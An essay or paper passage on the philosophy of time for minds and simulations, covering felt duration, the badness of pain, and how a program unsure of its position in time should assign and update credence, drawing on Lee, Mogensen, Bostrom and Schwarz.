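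When Hashlife first encounters a large block, it works out the block's future from smaller blocks, down to 4×4 squares, where it applies Conway's rule one generation at a time. It skips only computations it has already done elsewhere. By contrast, a program that uses a proof to jump straight to the final state computes none of the history in between. Someone who thinks that experience requires processing can therefore accept that Hashlife produces a life, perhaps with fewer separate episodes than the calendar suggests, but deny that the jump produces one.

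The physicist Anthony Aguirre's short story *A Simulacrum of Revenge* makes it harder to say where the processing is. A djinn wants to torment a human by simulating him in pain. At first it computes his quantum state one small time-step after another. Then it finds a shortcut from ordinary quantum mechanics. It can write the state as a sum of parts with definite energies *E*ₖ, and the state at any time *t* is then

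ψ(*t*) = Σ *c*ₖ e^(−*iE*ₖ*t*/ħ) φₖ

Each φₖ is one of the parts, *c*ₖ is its weight at the start, and ħ is a constant of nature. As time passes, each weight only rotates at its own steady rate. Finding the parts takes an enormous calculation, but the djinn can then put in any value of *t* and get the human's state at that time without computing any earlier state.

The djinn then worries. If it computes only a tenth of the time-steps, does the human suffer a tenth as much? Could he experience anything at a single time-step, in which he merely remembers suffering? Perhaps he suffered during the enormous calculation, but that calculation only changed how the djinn described the state, and it came before the djinn had chosen any value of *t*.

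On Wolpert's main formal definition, a computer simulates a universe if it can output that universe's state at any single future time we ask about, even if it uses a different program for each time. He also mentions a stricter kind, trajectory-simulation, in which the computer outputs the states at a list of times. These definitions suit his purpose of proving what computers can and can't predict. The djinn satisfies both, but the question it raises is still open. To count the human's steps, we would have to know which values of *t* are steps of his life, and the djinn's method lets the djinn choose them.

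Regehr's other example repeats steps instead of skipping them. In a method called Time Warp, several processors simulate different regions, and each may run ahead of its neighbors. If a processor then receives a message about something that should already have affected its region, it returns to an earlier state and runs forward again. The final result is always the same as if the processor had waited for the message. But a simulated person might suffer the same injury twice, or die and then be alive again after the processor goes back. She would remember only the run that was kept. Like the restarted program, she goes through the same simulated time more than once, and we can distinguish the occasions by when they happen in external time.

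Regehr concludes that the whole idea of simulating conscious beings is suspect. He prefers the explanation that every mathematically possible universe exists anyway, so running a simulation makes no difference to the people in it. That would resolve his puzzles, but it requires us to accept a very strong claim. We could instead give up the assumption that the final result alone determines what a subject went through, and ask how each state came about.

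### States out of order

In Egan's novel, Durham experiments on his Copy by computing its states out of order. In one trial he computes the state ten seconds ahead, then the states in between in reverse order, and the Copy notices nothing. Egan concedes that the trial as he wrote it is almost certainly impossible, because nobody could find the state at ten seconds without first computing thousands of states before it. He also concedes that the trials prove nothing, since the Copy's final state was certain from the start.

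The novel then introduces the "dust" idea. If the order of the Copy's states makes no difference to him, perhaps their location makes none either, and perhaps they need no computer. Any events we could match with his mental states, however scattered through space and time, would then be enough to make up his life.

If a shuffled life is possible, its centers can still be distinguished as long as each state occurs only once, because each state has its own external time and its own place in the Copy's memories, and either coordinate is enough to identify it. It is less clear whether the shuffled states belong to one life at all. Lewis required each stage of a person to depend on the stages just before it in personal time, which is why Fred and Sam were two people even though they matched perfectly. Whether shuffled states meet this requirement depends on how they are produced.

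Egan suggests a workable version of the experiment. The computer first runs through all ten seconds in order, using an obscure code for the states, and then writes them out in plain form in any order. Suppose it writes them out backward. An error in the plain version of the state at five seconds would not have changed the plain version at six, so the plain states don't depend on one another. They match only because they all come from the coded run, much as the demon's memory of Fred could explain why Sam resembled him. The coded states do depend on one another, in the usual order. By Lewis's standard, the Copy lived through the ten seconds once, in order, during the coded run, and the backward output is a recording of that run.

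A computer could also go backward by working out each state from the one after it. This isn't generally possible in Life, where a grid with a single living cell and a grid with none are both followed by an empty grid, so the previous state can't be worked out from an empty grid. Under rules that do allow it, each state would depend on the one after it, which holds more memories. Lewis's conditions require a single ordering in which the subject gains memories and each stage depends on the one before it. No ordering meets both conditions here, because the subject steadily loses memories when the stages are ordered by dependence. Wasserman's causal definition, which drops the condition about memories, would give the subject a personal time that runs from the tenth second to the first.

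The dust fails the test because nothing in one speck depends on anything in another. Egan anticipates this objection and replies that, on the dust theory, causality is nothing more than correlation between states, so the specks need nothing further. But a correlation is a pattern across many cases. When a computer runs the Copy, a different state at one moment would lead to a different state at the next, and we can confirm this by running it again from other starting points. Someone who picks out specks to fit the Copy's life has found only a single run of matches, which is not a correlation. If the first speck had been different, the second would not have changed, and the match would have failed.

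Hashlife passes the test that the dust fails, because the woman's later state depends on her earlier one even when the answer is already in storage. The program uses the present contents of the sealed room to find the right record of its future. If the woman had broken her arm on Wednesday, the program would have found a different record, or computed a new one, and she would have had a broken arm at the end of Thursday.

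Egan doesn't take the dust idea very seriously, though he says he has never heard a convincing refutation of it on purely logical grounds. He doubts it because our universe is too orderly. If every arrangement of dust that contained an observer were real, observers surrounded by chaos would outnumber those who live under simple, uniform laws by billions to one. This order is evidence against the idea only if we should expect to be among the more numerous observers, which is a claim about how to divide credence between positions. Lewis's causal requirement rules out the idea without that assumption.

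## Is elapsed processing the same as felt duration?

A count of steps or simulated seconds measures how much processing a subject has been through. The amount of processing differs from how long an experience feels while it lasts, and both differ from how long the experience seems in retrospect to have lasted. We might expect the count to measure felt duration as well, because a mind that does twice as much in an hour seems to have had a longer hour.

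In *Subjective Duration* (2013), the philosopher Geoffrey Lee discusses an experiment that helps to separate elapsed processing from felt duration. Stetson and colleagues had people fall from a raised platform while watching a display that alternated slightly too fast for them to read. If fear made experience run in slow motion, the display should have become legible during the fall. It stayed illegible, but the participants judged afterward that their own falls had taken much longer than other people's. Stetson and colleagues concluded that the fall seemed longer only in retrospect. They assumed that slow-motion experience would bring sharper vision, which Lee doubts.

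The felt duration of an experience is also not just how long its subject believes it lasts. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Andreas Mogensen imagines someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes before, during and after that it lasts no more than five. Her mistaken belief does not make her any better off.

### Quickly and Slowly

Lee imagines two subjects, Quickly and Slowly. Slowly experiences a one-second event the way Quickly experiences a two-second event, and the same holds for other durations and for rates of change. The world therefore seems to move twice as fast to Quickly as to Slowly. Neither is misperceiving, since this is how each perceives the world when everything is working normally. Hummingbirds and people may differ in this way.

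Lee offers three arguments that experience has no felt length of its own. The opposing view, which Lee calls the phenomenal metric view, is that every stretch of experience has such a length. The length is "phenomenal" because it is part of what the experience is like for its subject, and it doesn't depend on what the subject thinks about it later. This view would explain Slowly's case by saying that Slowly gets through more felt length per minute. It would also provide an obvious way to measure personal time.

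### Does all experience stretch together?

Lee argues that duration illusions are more local than they would be if a single metric covered the whole stream of experience. With a single metric, stretching what someone sees should also stretch what they hear at the same moment. Lee's main evidence comes from the oddball effect, in which an unexpected item in a series of repeated ones seems to last longer than the rest.

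Pariyadath and Eagleman (2007), in *The Effect of Predictability on Subjective Duration*, showed people a repeated photograph with a different one, the oddball, somewhere in the series. The oddball seemed to last about 12 percent longer than it did. They then played a tone with each picture, and in another test made the pictures flicker ten times a second. If the whole experience had stretched by 12 percent, the flicker should have looked like about nine flashes a second, and a tone of 391 hertz might have sounded like one of about 349. But participants judged both pitch and flicker accurately. The oddballs in these tests were pictures, although Lee describes the result as an auditory oddball failing to slow a visual flicker.

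The result is weaker evidence than it seems. Pariyadath and Eagleman point out that the inner ear encodes pitch directly and that dedicated low-level mechanisms encode flicker, so these may be the judgments least likely to shift. They also mention earlier work in which the duration of an accompanying tone did stretch with the oddball. Van Wassenhove, Buonomano and colleagues (2008), in *Distortions of Subjective Time Perception Within and Across Senses*, could lengthen or shorten the apparent duration of a sound by showing a conflicting image. He, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *The speed and temporal frequency of visual apparent motion*, also found that visual motion affects how long a tone seems to last.

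Even so, if both senses shared a single metric, sounds and images should affect each other's apparent duration equally, but van Wassenhove and colleagues found that sounds seldom changed how long an image seemed to last. A defender of felt length could give each sense its own metric, but Lee then asks how many independently stretchable streams there are.

All these experiments used stimuli of around half a second. *Perception of short, but not long, time intervals is modality specific* reports evidence from brain recordings that the separation between the senses doesn't extend to longer intervals, so we may learn little from the illusions about an hour of pain.

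### Experience in atoms

Lee's second argument concerns how experience is organized in time. Suppose you hear one note and then another. On the extensional view, your experience of the sequence is a process that has hearing the first note as one part and hearing the second as a later part. On the atomic view, which Lee prefers, a single experience presents the first note as earlier than the second and has no shorter experiences as parts. The order is in what the experience presents, much as a short sentence can describe a long war.

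Atoms may overlap, and they need not be instantaneous, because the brain process behind each one takes time. But on this view only atoms have any character of their own. Each atom may present the notes as a certain time apart, but a five-minute stretch is a series of atoms. There is nothing it is like to have the series beyond what each atom is like, so the stretch has no felt length of its own.

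Lee's main reason for atomism is how brains seem to extract information about time. Signals reach the eye over time, and in models of motion perception, the brain compares earlier signals with later ones and produces a result that represents the whole change at once. Lee thinks experience depends on that result and not on the drawn-out process that leads to it.

The argument depends on atomism, one of several rival theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness*. Someone who thinks experiences are extended processes can accept everything Lee says about the brain's computations and still deny that experience begins only when those computations finish.

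### Is a busier hour a longer one?

Felt duration may just be an amount of processing. *Entropic Time, Psychophysics, and Deformed Neural Dynamics* (2026) takes this position, holding that a second feels longer when it contains more distinguishable internal events. If so, a step count in suitable units would also measure felt duration.

Lee considers several measures of this kind, including the size of the brain's representation of a scene and how finely the senses separate one event from the next. He objects that such a quantity could at most help *cause* an impression of duration. Suppose the brain estimates elapsed time by tallying the information it handles. If we disabled the tally, the information would flow as before, but the subject would have no sense of how long anything took. Another creature might time events with a dedicated internal clock that didn't depend on the flow of information.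 Similarly, a program that sorts a million records completes many steps, but nothing in it registers how many unless it also keeps a counter.

This shows that processing is different from the *perception* of duration. A busy hour could still contain more experience than an idle one, even if the person doesn't perceive the difference. Lee accepts that information flow is an interesting measure of how much experience someone has, and denies only that it measures felt duration.

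Lee also appeals to everyday cases. Closing your eyes shuts out a lot of information without making time speed up. Hearing separates events much more finely than vision does, but he says time doesn't seem to pass more slowly in hearing. This last claim now looks doubtful because of Bratzke (2025), *Do "auditory" and "visual" time really feel the same?*, in which 67 people judged tones and blue squares lasting from a fifth of a second to five seconds. They judged that the tones lasted longer than the squares and that time passed more slowly during the tones. Bratzke didn't test whether hearing's finer resolution was the reason, so the result weakens one of Lee's examples but doesn't establish the theory he was attacking.

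### People who see the world sped up

Some people report that everything around them has sped up. Peter White's *The curious case of the fast feelers* draws on a survey of 84 clinical reports of distorted time, of which 33 describe events going too fast and 16 describe events going too slowly. One stroke patient saw the hospital's doctors move as if in a film running too fast.

These patients can't be taking in events faster than the events happen, or they would soon be perceiving the future. White proposes that the brain keeps a detailed record of roughly the last second and labels each item with how long ago it occurred. A separate mechanism updates the labels. If it runs at half the proper rate, something that happened 400 milliseconds ago is labelled as 200 milliseconds old, and a movement seems to have taken half as long as it did. Events then seem too fast only once they have happened.

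On this account, the patient's perceptual processing runs at its normal rate, and only the labels are wrong. A patient and a healthy visitor could process the same scene at the same pace and still differ in how fast it seemed to unfold. White's account also fits Lee's atomism well, because the whole labeled record exists at a single moment.

White presents the idea as a conjecture. He suggests that closed loops of neurons might drive the labels, but the evidence for neurons firing in such regular sequences comes from other species, mainly birds. The account also covers only the apparent pace of events over a fraction of a second. White thinks patients' reports that time itself is dragging have a different cause.

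### How long it seemed

Lee's own position is the retrospective view. A long stretch of experience has a felt length only in the sense that it seems to the subject, looking back, to have lasted a certain time. The subject can look back before the experience ends, as when someone five minutes into a headache has a sense of how long it has lasted. Slowly would have the impression of a longer headache than Quickly would.

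The most serious objection is that this wrongly makes the length of a pain depend on how long it seems afterward. Suppose a doctor warns you that a procedure will be long and painful, but promises to alter your memory immediately afterward so that it seems to have been short. The promise would hardly reassure you. Some anesthetics are said to remove only the memory of pain and not the pain itself, which many people find disturbing for the same reason. And if a pain is so bad that the sufferer loses all sense of time, there may be no later impression of its length.

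Lee accepts these consequences. He says that nothing we can observe in our own experience contradicts the retrospective view, and that our belief in an intrinsic difference between five minutes of pain and an hour of it is a theoretical assumption. But the objection also rests on what we have reason to avoid, and we don't learn that only by introspection.

### An hour of pain at double speed

Lee tests our intuitions with a choice between two sessions of pain, each lasting an hour by the clock at the same constant intensity. Just before one session, someone doubles the speed of all the processing in your brain, and you know that the hour will in some sense be just like two hours of ordinary pain. He thinks most people would choose the session at normal speed.

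The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues measure the amount of pain in an episode by adding up its intensity over clock time. If *i*(*t*) is the intensity at time *t*, the total is

∫ *i*(*t*) d*t*

At a constant intensity of 6, both sessions come to 6 units. To get the answer most people would give, we have to include the rate *r*(*t*) at which subjective time passes:

∫ *i*(*t*) *r*(*t*) d*t*

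With *r* equal to 2 in the fast session, the total is 12. But it is hard to say what *r* measures. If *r* is the pace of processing, it is 2 by stipulation. If *r* is the rate at which felt duration passes, Lee thinks there is no such rate. If *r* depends on later impressions, a doctor could halve it after the pain has ended.

Atomism makes the problem worse. You feel pain of the same intensity at every moment of both sessions, so we can match the sessions moment for moment and find no difference in the pain itself. Lee notes that we can also match five minutes of constant pain with fifteen, by pairing each time *t* in the shorter one with 3*t* in the longer. If clock time is not part of what a pain is like, nothing in how these pains feel makes one more pain than the other. Lee suggests that many of our preferences about pain may lack the basis we thought they had, and may need revising.

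Mogensen thinks the longer pain is plainly worse, but doubts that subjective duration matters in itself. He takes the best available theories of what makes time feel slow and asks whether the feature each one identifies would make a pain worse.

According to one theory, time feels slow when we are aware of our thoughts racing ahead of events. This fits accounts of life-threatening accidents. One student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour felt that the car took five minutes to stop. But Mogensen sees no reason why a pain of the same intensity should be worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts move quickly compared with the outside world.

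According to another view, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer when it takes up more of them. Evidence that the brain's alpha rhythm sets the frame rate is mixed. Mogensen cites an experiment in which speeding up or slowing down the rhythm changed how long people judged a stimulus to last. However, *Individual alpha frequency predicts the sensitivity of time perception* links a person's natural rhythm to how well they tell durations apart, not to whether durations seem long or short.

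Even if the theory is true, we need to know why more frames would mean more pain. We can't simply count frames, because a mind whose experience was continuous might have only one frame, and eight hours of pain would then be no worse for it than a second. Mogensen considers two better explanations:

- **Finer detail.** Suppose that badness rises faster than intensity, for example as its square. A pain that alternates between intensities of 2 and 8 then has a badness of 4 + 64 = 68 over two moments. A mind with slower frames might blur these into two moments at 5, with a badness of 25 + 25 = 50. But this makes no difference to a pain of constant intensity, such as the one in Lee's example.
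- **Smaller gaps.** Perhaps we are briefly unconscious between frames, and faster frames leave less time in the gaps. If each frame lasts 30 milliseconds and the gap after it 10, closing the gaps entirely would add a third to the pain, however fast the mind ran. But the pain would then be worse because it filled more clock time.

Mogensen concludes that subjective duration doesn't matter in itself on any account we have of it, though he leaves open that someone may find an account on which it does. One might object that pain also sounds unimportant when we describe it as the firing of neurons. He answers that accounts of subjective duration describe it in terms taken from experience, so our reactions to them should count for more than our reactions to the neural description of pain.

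### One life at two speeds

Many people find a case about simulation more convincing. Probes record everything that happens in Simone's nervous system from birth to death, and after her death people use the recordings to simulate her whole life. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades. If a simulation can be conscious, both runs contain the same experiences. It is natural to think that they also contain the same amount of suffering, in which case clock time can't be what matters.

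One reason to think so is that Simone couldn't tell the runs apart. Mogensen replies that this depends on which moments we compare. If the fast run fits eighty years into forty minutes, then ten minutes after the start she is twenty years old in that run and a newborn in the slow one. The runs are indistinguishable only if we match moments by her stage of life, which seems to assume that clock time is irrelevant.

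Perhaps it is enough that *some* way of matching the moments makes them indistinguishable. To test this, Mogensen imagines a mind with almost no memory that feels a constant pain for one second, and compares this with the same mind feeling the same pain for two seconds. If we match each time *t* in the first pain with 2*t* in the second, the mind can't distinguish any moment from its counterpart. But surely the two-second pain is worse.

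A defender of the simulation argument can reply that a simulation has steps, and require that we match each step with its counterpart. If the longer pain took twice as many steps, no such matching exists, and everyone can agree that it is worse. If it took the same steps at half the speed, this is Simone's case again, and the longer pain is less obviously worse. Neither matching by steps nor matching by the clock is neutral between the two sides.

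Another reason comes from computation. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, specifies the order of its states but not how long each one lasts. If a mind is such a computation, its speed might seem irrelevant to what it feels. Mogensen replies that experience takes time, so a model that leaves time out is incomplete, and the omission doesn't show that speed is irrelevant to the mind.

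But we can make the same case without any model of computation. Imagine two brains that go through the same physical events, except that one goes through them twice as fast. It is hard to believe that the faster brain suffers only half as much from the same toothache. Mogensen would reply that a list of events without their durations is also incomplete. That is true, but a description can be incomplete without omitting anything that affects how bad a pain is. His reply defeats an argument for ignoring clock time, but it gives no reason to think that clock time matters.

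If the two toothaches are equally bad, then half an hour in the fast brain is as bad as an hour in the slow one. An hour in the fast brain is therefore as bad as two hours in the slow one, which is the usual verdict about Lee's double-speed hour. We can reach this verdict without appealing to felt duration, by assuming only that the same processing contains the same amount of pain. We also don't need to choose a unit for counting steps, because each event in one brain has a counterpart in the other. We would need a unit to compare a person with a honeybee, because their brains don't match event for event.

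For simulations, much depends on what the subject feels between steps. Slowing a computer's clock mostly lengthens the wait between one operation and the next. If the subject feels nothing during the waits, a slow run spreads the same experience over more time without adding any pain, even in clock time. Mogensen acknowledges that someone who accepts gaps in experience could say this. If an experience persists until the next state replaces it, as a screen holds its image, the subject spends more clock time in pain during a slow run. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) quotes the philosopher Derek Shiller, who asks whether an experience lasts for 1,000 years if we pause the computation in the middle of it for that long, or whether the subject feels nothing. If the experience lasts, a program paused while suffering on Friday and resumed on Monday would be in pain all weekend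 but remember it as an instant. That is hard to accept if the program is just a file on a disk during the pause.

Nick Bostrom (2006), in *Desire, time and ethical weight*, argues that desires have more ethical weight the longer they last, measured in subjective time. He gives no weight to desires that exist only while their subject is unconscious, so a desire would gain no weight from a long suspension. Using subjective time is less plausible for desires about the outside world. If two people both want a war to end, and one of them thinks twice as fast, it isn't clear that her wish should count for twice as much.

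### Order without length

Personal time can order a subject's stages even if experience has no felt length. On Lee's view, an hour of pain is a series of atoms, and we can say which came earlier without saying how far apart they felt, much as we could order the changeless sufferer's stages by causation. Where personal time does have lengths, they don't depend on how long anything felt. A beard that takes a week to grow marks a week of its owner's personal time, whether the week felt long or short.

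Felt duration in Lee's retrospective sense would make a poor coordinate for a center. Suppose a patient's pain seems at 2:00 to have lasted an hour, but at 2:05, as it fades, seems to have lasted only twenty minutes. If we ordered her stages by these impressions, 2:05 would come before 2:00. "This has felt like an hour" is still a belief about her own position, true at 2:00 and false at 2:05, but a center needs a coordinate other than felt duration to distinguish the two moments.

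## How should a subject assign credence to its possible moments?

A subject that has lost track of its position has to divide its credence among several centers. We can usually label those centers with either external or personal times, because one converts into the other, but the labels don't settle how much credence each center should get. One natural policy is to give equal credence to equal stretches of one's life. This policy depends on how we measure the stretches, because two stretches that are equal by a wall clock can contain very different numbers of the subject's own steps.

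A subject that knows its position in time still has to keep revising its belief about that position as time passes, and the revision could follow either external time or the subject's personal time.

### A random moment of one's life

Bostrom (2000), in *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*, divides each observer's life into brief segments of equal length, called observer-moments. He proposes that observers should always reason as if their present observer-moment were a random sample from all past, present and future observer-moments. The chapter *Observation Selection Theory*, in his later book, refines this rule by limiting the sample to a reference class, the set of observer-moments among which observers should count their present one.

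That chapter's simplest case is Mr. Amnesiac, the only observer who ever exists. He spends two hours in Room 1, then one hour in Room 2, where his life ends. His memories fade almost at once, but he can read about the whole arrangement on posters in both rooms. Two thirds of his observer-moments are in Room 1, so at every moment his credence that he is in Room 1 should be 2/3.

Bostrom uses a betting argument to support the same answer for two forgetful observers, one who spends two hours in Room 1 and one who spends an hour in Room 2. He imagines that every five minutes, each observer has to bet on which room they are in. Together they make 24 bets in Room 1 and 12 in Room 2, so the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if the holder is in Room 1 is about 67 cents. The result is the same whether observer-moments last five seconds or five minutes, as long as they all have the same length.

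Bostrom calls the weight that each observer-moment gets its sampling density, and he thinks equal stretches of subjective time should probably get equal weight. Subjective time here means the amount of thinking and experience that takes place, not the subject's estimate of how long an interval lasts. If two similar minds ran on two computers, the mind on the computer with the faster clock rate would have more observer-moments per second. Bostrom suggests that thoughts might be an even more basic unit than observer-moments, and asks whether clear or intense thoughts should get more weight than muddled ones. He leaves these questions open, and his later argument doesn't depend on subjective time.

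Mr. Amnesiac's case can't help us choose between measuring by clock time and measuring by amount of processing. He spends twice as long in Room 1 as in Room 2 and presumably does twice as much thinking, so both measures give the same answer. We need a case in which they give different answers.

### Fast steps and slow steps

Suppose a program runs for 1,000 steps. The first 500 take one hour, and then an operator moves it to a slower machine, where the last 500 take nine hours. The program knows this schedule but has no evidence about where it is in it. Its credence that it is in the first 500 steps is 1/10 if it spreads its credence evenly over external time, and 1/2 if it spreads it evenly over steps. Adlam calls this pure uncertainty because all the candidate positions lie in a single world, so further facts about that world's history wouldn't help the program locate itself.

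Bostrom's remark about clock rates supports a credence of 1/2. The first machine runs nine times as many steps per hour, which exactly makes up for the shorter time. If the program asks itself at every step which half it is in, it asks 500 times in each half. The question and the evidence are the same at the fast steps as at the slow ones.

However, someone who checked on the program at a random time would find it in its second half nine times out of ten. If the program believed "I am in the first half" throughout the run, including during each slow step, the belief would be true for one hour and false for nine.

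Bets seem to offer a test. Suppose a bookmaker visits the program once, at a random moment in the ten hours, and offers it a ticket that pays $1 if the program is in the first half of its steps. Over many runs, one ticket in ten pays, so the fair price is 10 cents. A program that paid 50 cents would lose 40 cents per run on average. Now suppose the bookmaker asks the program to price a ticket at every step. Half of the tickets pay, so the fair price is 50 cents. A program that sold all 1,000 tickets for 10 cents each would collect $100 and pay out $500.

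Each betting schedule favors the measure it already uses. Halpern and Tuttle (1993), in *Knowledge, probability, and adversaries*, make a related point about computer systems in general. They treat each way of assigning probabilities as a bet against a particular opponent. For asynchronous systems, whose processes share no clock, they need an extra opponent who chooses when the bet takes place.

The bets are even less decisive than this suggests, because the program can treat an offer as evidence. A fast step lasts 7.2 seconds and a slow one 64.8 seconds, so a single random visit is nine times as likely to fall in any given slow step as in any given fast one. A program that spreads its credence evenly over steps should therefore lower its credence in the first half from 1/2 to 1/10 when the bookmaker arrives, and pay 10 cents. If the bookmaker makes an offer at every step, offers come nine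 times as often in the first hour as later. A program that spreads its credence evenly over hours should raise its credence from 1/10 to 1/2 when an offer arrives. Either program ends up with the fair price under either schedule, so the bets don't show what it should believe when no bet is offered.

We could instead ask which credence would be most accurate. Builes, in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, measures inaccuracy by the square of the distance between a credence and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0. Suppose the program has the same credence *c* in being in the first half throughout its run. Its average inaccuracy over the ten hours is

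(1/10)(1 − *c*)² + (9/10)*c*²

which is lowest when *c* is 1/10. Its average inaccuracy over the thousand steps is

(1/2)(1 − *c*)² + (1/2)*c*²

which is lowest when *c* is 1/2. To take the average, we have to choose between hours and steps again.

### Regrouping the steps

Counting steps is less reliable than counting hours because what counts as one step depends on how we describe the machine. Grouping the steps differently can change the answer.

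| What counts as one unit | Units in the first half | Units in the second half | Credence in the first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 500 | 500 | 1/2 |
| Two steps | 250 | 250 | 1/2 |
| Ten fast steps or one slow step | 50 | 500 | 1/11 |
| One fast step or a ninth of a slow step | 500 | 4,500 | 1/10 |
| One hour | 1 | 9 | 1/10 |

Bostrom's observation that the length of an observer-moment doesn't matter applies to the first two rows, where the grouping is the same throughout. It doesn't rule out the next two, because we can call those groupings uneven only if we already know which steps are equal. Those groupings can also reflect real differences between the machines. If the slower machine uses simpler instructions, it may carry out nine instructions for each one on the first machine.

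Sometimes there is a good reason to prefer one grouping. If the program simulates a person and each step adds the same amount of simulated time, 1/2 is the natural answer for a defender of steps. For a program that sorts records, it is hard to say why 1/2 is better than 1/11.

External time doesn't depend on how we describe the program, but it may still be the wrong measure. Suppose the second half is slow only because the machine waits for 57.6 seconds after each step, and the program believes nothing while it waits. The program then spends one hour in each half believing something. It can't wonder about its position during the waits, so they should get no credence, and spreading credence evenly over the remaining external time also gives 1/2. The answer 1/10 therefore requires each slow step to be a longer stretch of believing, rather than a short one followed by a wait. Slowing a computer's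 clock mostly lengthens the waits, so the personal-time and external-time measures may disagree less often for real programs than the original example suggests.

### Why a god has to keep changing her mind

A subject that always knows its position avoids these problems but still has to update. Valente's *Now and Then* describes Chronos, a god who knows the complete history of a deterministic world and is always certain what time it is. She has nothing to learn, but when the time is *n* she believes "it is now *n*", and a moment later she has to believe "it is now *n* + 1" instead. Ordinary conditionalization can't produce this change, just as it can't in Meacham's example of someone watching a clock.

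In *Dynamic Beliefs and the Passage of Time*, Bradley (2013) argues that someone who thinks "today is Monday" on Monday and "yesterday was Monday" on Tuesday has kept a single belief rather than changed their mind. He follows Perry in giving a belief two parts, a content and a role. The content concerns a particular day, and its truth value never changes. The role is how the subject grasps that content, as "today" or as "yesterday". Bradley calls a change of role "mutation". He holds that a rational subject's credence in a content can change only by conditionalization on new evidence, not by mutation alone.

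Bradley's view explains well why Chronos seems not to have learned or unlearned anything. It is less helpful for a subject that can't tell how much time has passed, because the right new role depends on the interval. After one night "today" should become "yesterday", but after twenty years it should not. Bradley restricts his account to subjects that haven't lost track of time, and he thinks it isn't obvious that Rip van Winkle, who slept for twenty years without knowing it, still has the belief he expressed at bedtime by saying "today is Monday".

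### Moving to the next center

Wolfgang Schwarz has developed a rule that covers subjects who do lose track. In *Belief update across fission* (2015), he represents a life as a path through centered worlds. Napoleon's path begins with a center at which he is a baby on Corsica and ends with one at which he is 51 and on St. Helena. Each center except the last has a successor. To update, a subject first moves the credence of every center to that center's successor and then conditionalizes on the new evidence. Engineers and computer scientists have long used similar two-stage procedures.

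If *A*⁺ means that *A* will be true at the next center, and *E* is the new evidence, the rule is

*P*₂(*A*) = *P*₁(*A*⁺ | *E*⁺)

When a subject receives new evidence *E*, its new credence in *A* equals its old credence that *A* would be true at the next center, given that *E* would be true there. Suppose a subject divides its credence among three centers in the ratio 5 : 4 : 1. If the new evidence is consistent with all three successors, the subject divides its credence among them in the same ratio. If the evidence rules out the third center's successor, the subject divides its credence between the other two in the ratio 5 : 4. An omniscient subject like Chronos moves all her credence to the next center.

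In *Changing minds in a changing world*, Schwarz says the shift takes the subject to the next point at which information arrives, so the next center need not be a fixed amount of external time away. The rule therefore relies on an order of the subject's own stages, as personal time does, but doesn't require a measure of how far apart they are.

In the post *Belief update*, Schwarz contrasts this with rules that move every center forward by an interval of external time, using the subject's later estimate of how long it has been. He calls these "pulling" rules and his own a "pushing" rule, because the earlier belief state determines the shift in his. He argues against pulling with the example of a patient about to go into a coma. She is 90 percent confident that she will wake after a week and 10 percent confident that she will wake after a day. She knows that, either way, she will wake feeling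 as if only a day or two has passed. Since she expected that feeling, she should ignore it and remain 90 percent confident that a week has passed.

A pulling rule leads her astray. Suppose that on waking her sense of time gives 90 percent to one day and 1 percent to a week. The rule then moves 90 percent of the credence in the one-day coma to the moment at which that coma ends, but only 1 percent of the credence in the week-long coma to the moment at which *that* one ends. The results are

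one day: 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09

one week: 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009

Most of the remaining credence falls on moments when she would still be unconscious, and she can rule those out because she is awake. She ends up ten times as confident that the coma lasted a day as that it lasted a week, though she had excellent reason to expect a week. A more careful pulling rule could let her use her beliefs from before the coma to correct her sense of time, but relying on earlier beliefs in this way is what Schwarz recommends.

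### A pause of unknown length

We can apply the pushing rule to a variant of the earlier ten-hour pause after step 1,000. At noon the operator tosses a fair coin. The program continues at once if the coin lands heads, and stops until 10 p.m. if it lands tails. The program knows the time, its step number and the plan, but doesn't see the coin.

At noon the program divides its credence equally between a world where the coin lands heads and one where it lands tails. In both worlds its next center is at step 1,001. In the heads world that center is at noon, if we ignore the length of a step, and in the tails world it is at 10 p.m. The shift therefore gives:

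| Belief at the next center | Credence |
|---|---|
| "I am at step 1,001" | 1 |
| "It is noon" | 1/2 |
| "It is 10 p.m." | 1/2 |

Personal order determines the program's next center within each world, while the program divides its credence about the hour evenly, regardless of how long the pause actually lasted. Schwarz similarly says that someone who falls asleep unsure whether they will wake before or after midnight should divide their credence the same way when they wake, however long they slept.

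The program can then conditionalize on anything it notices. If it finds an email that had a 20 percent chance of arriving by noon and an 80 percent chance of arriving by 10 p.m., its credence that it is 10 p.m. should rise from 1/2 to 4/5. A program that used its step count to estimate the interval would make the patient's mistake. The count is no evidence of the pause's length, because it goes up by one whether the pause lasts ten hours or no time at all.

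Bradley's account also keeps the program's credence in tails at 1/2, since nothing the program has learned bears on the coin. But there is no single correct way to convert "it is noon now" into a new belief about the hour. "It was noon at my previous step" is true however the coin landed, because it locates noon by the program's personal order.

This problem is easier than the one about fast and slow steps. Step 1,001 happens at only one time in each world, so the program is unsure which world it is in. It can divide its credence between the worlds using the coin's probabilities, without having to treat itself as a random sample.

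Sampling could change the answer only if the suspended hours counted as moments at which the program might have found itself. Suppose the program runs for ten hours, excluding any pause. In the tails world, it would then be suspended for ten of its twenty hours. If it gave those hours the same weight as the others, finding itself running would be evidence against the long pause, and its credence in tails would fall to 1/3.

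A thought experiment in Bostrom's thesis suggests that the suspended hours should have no weight. A person always appears in Room 1, and if a coin lands heads, something also appears in Room 2. You learn that you are in Room 1. If the thing in Room 2 would be another person, Bostrom's working assumption there is that your credence in heads should be 1/3, because on heads you might have been that person. If it would be a stone, your credence should be 1/2, because you could never have been unsure whether you were the stone. A program on a disk is like the stone in this respect, because it can't wonder whether it is running. Bostrom's later chapter offers a way to avoid the drop to 1/3 even with a second person, by letting observer-moments with different information belong to different reference classes.

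Another argument doesn't depend on reference classes. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) defends the principle that a subject should not revise its beliefs because of information it knew it would receive. The program knew at noon that it would find itself running at step 1,001 however the coin landed, so finding itself there gives it no reason to change its mind about the coin.

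### Do earlier beliefs matter?

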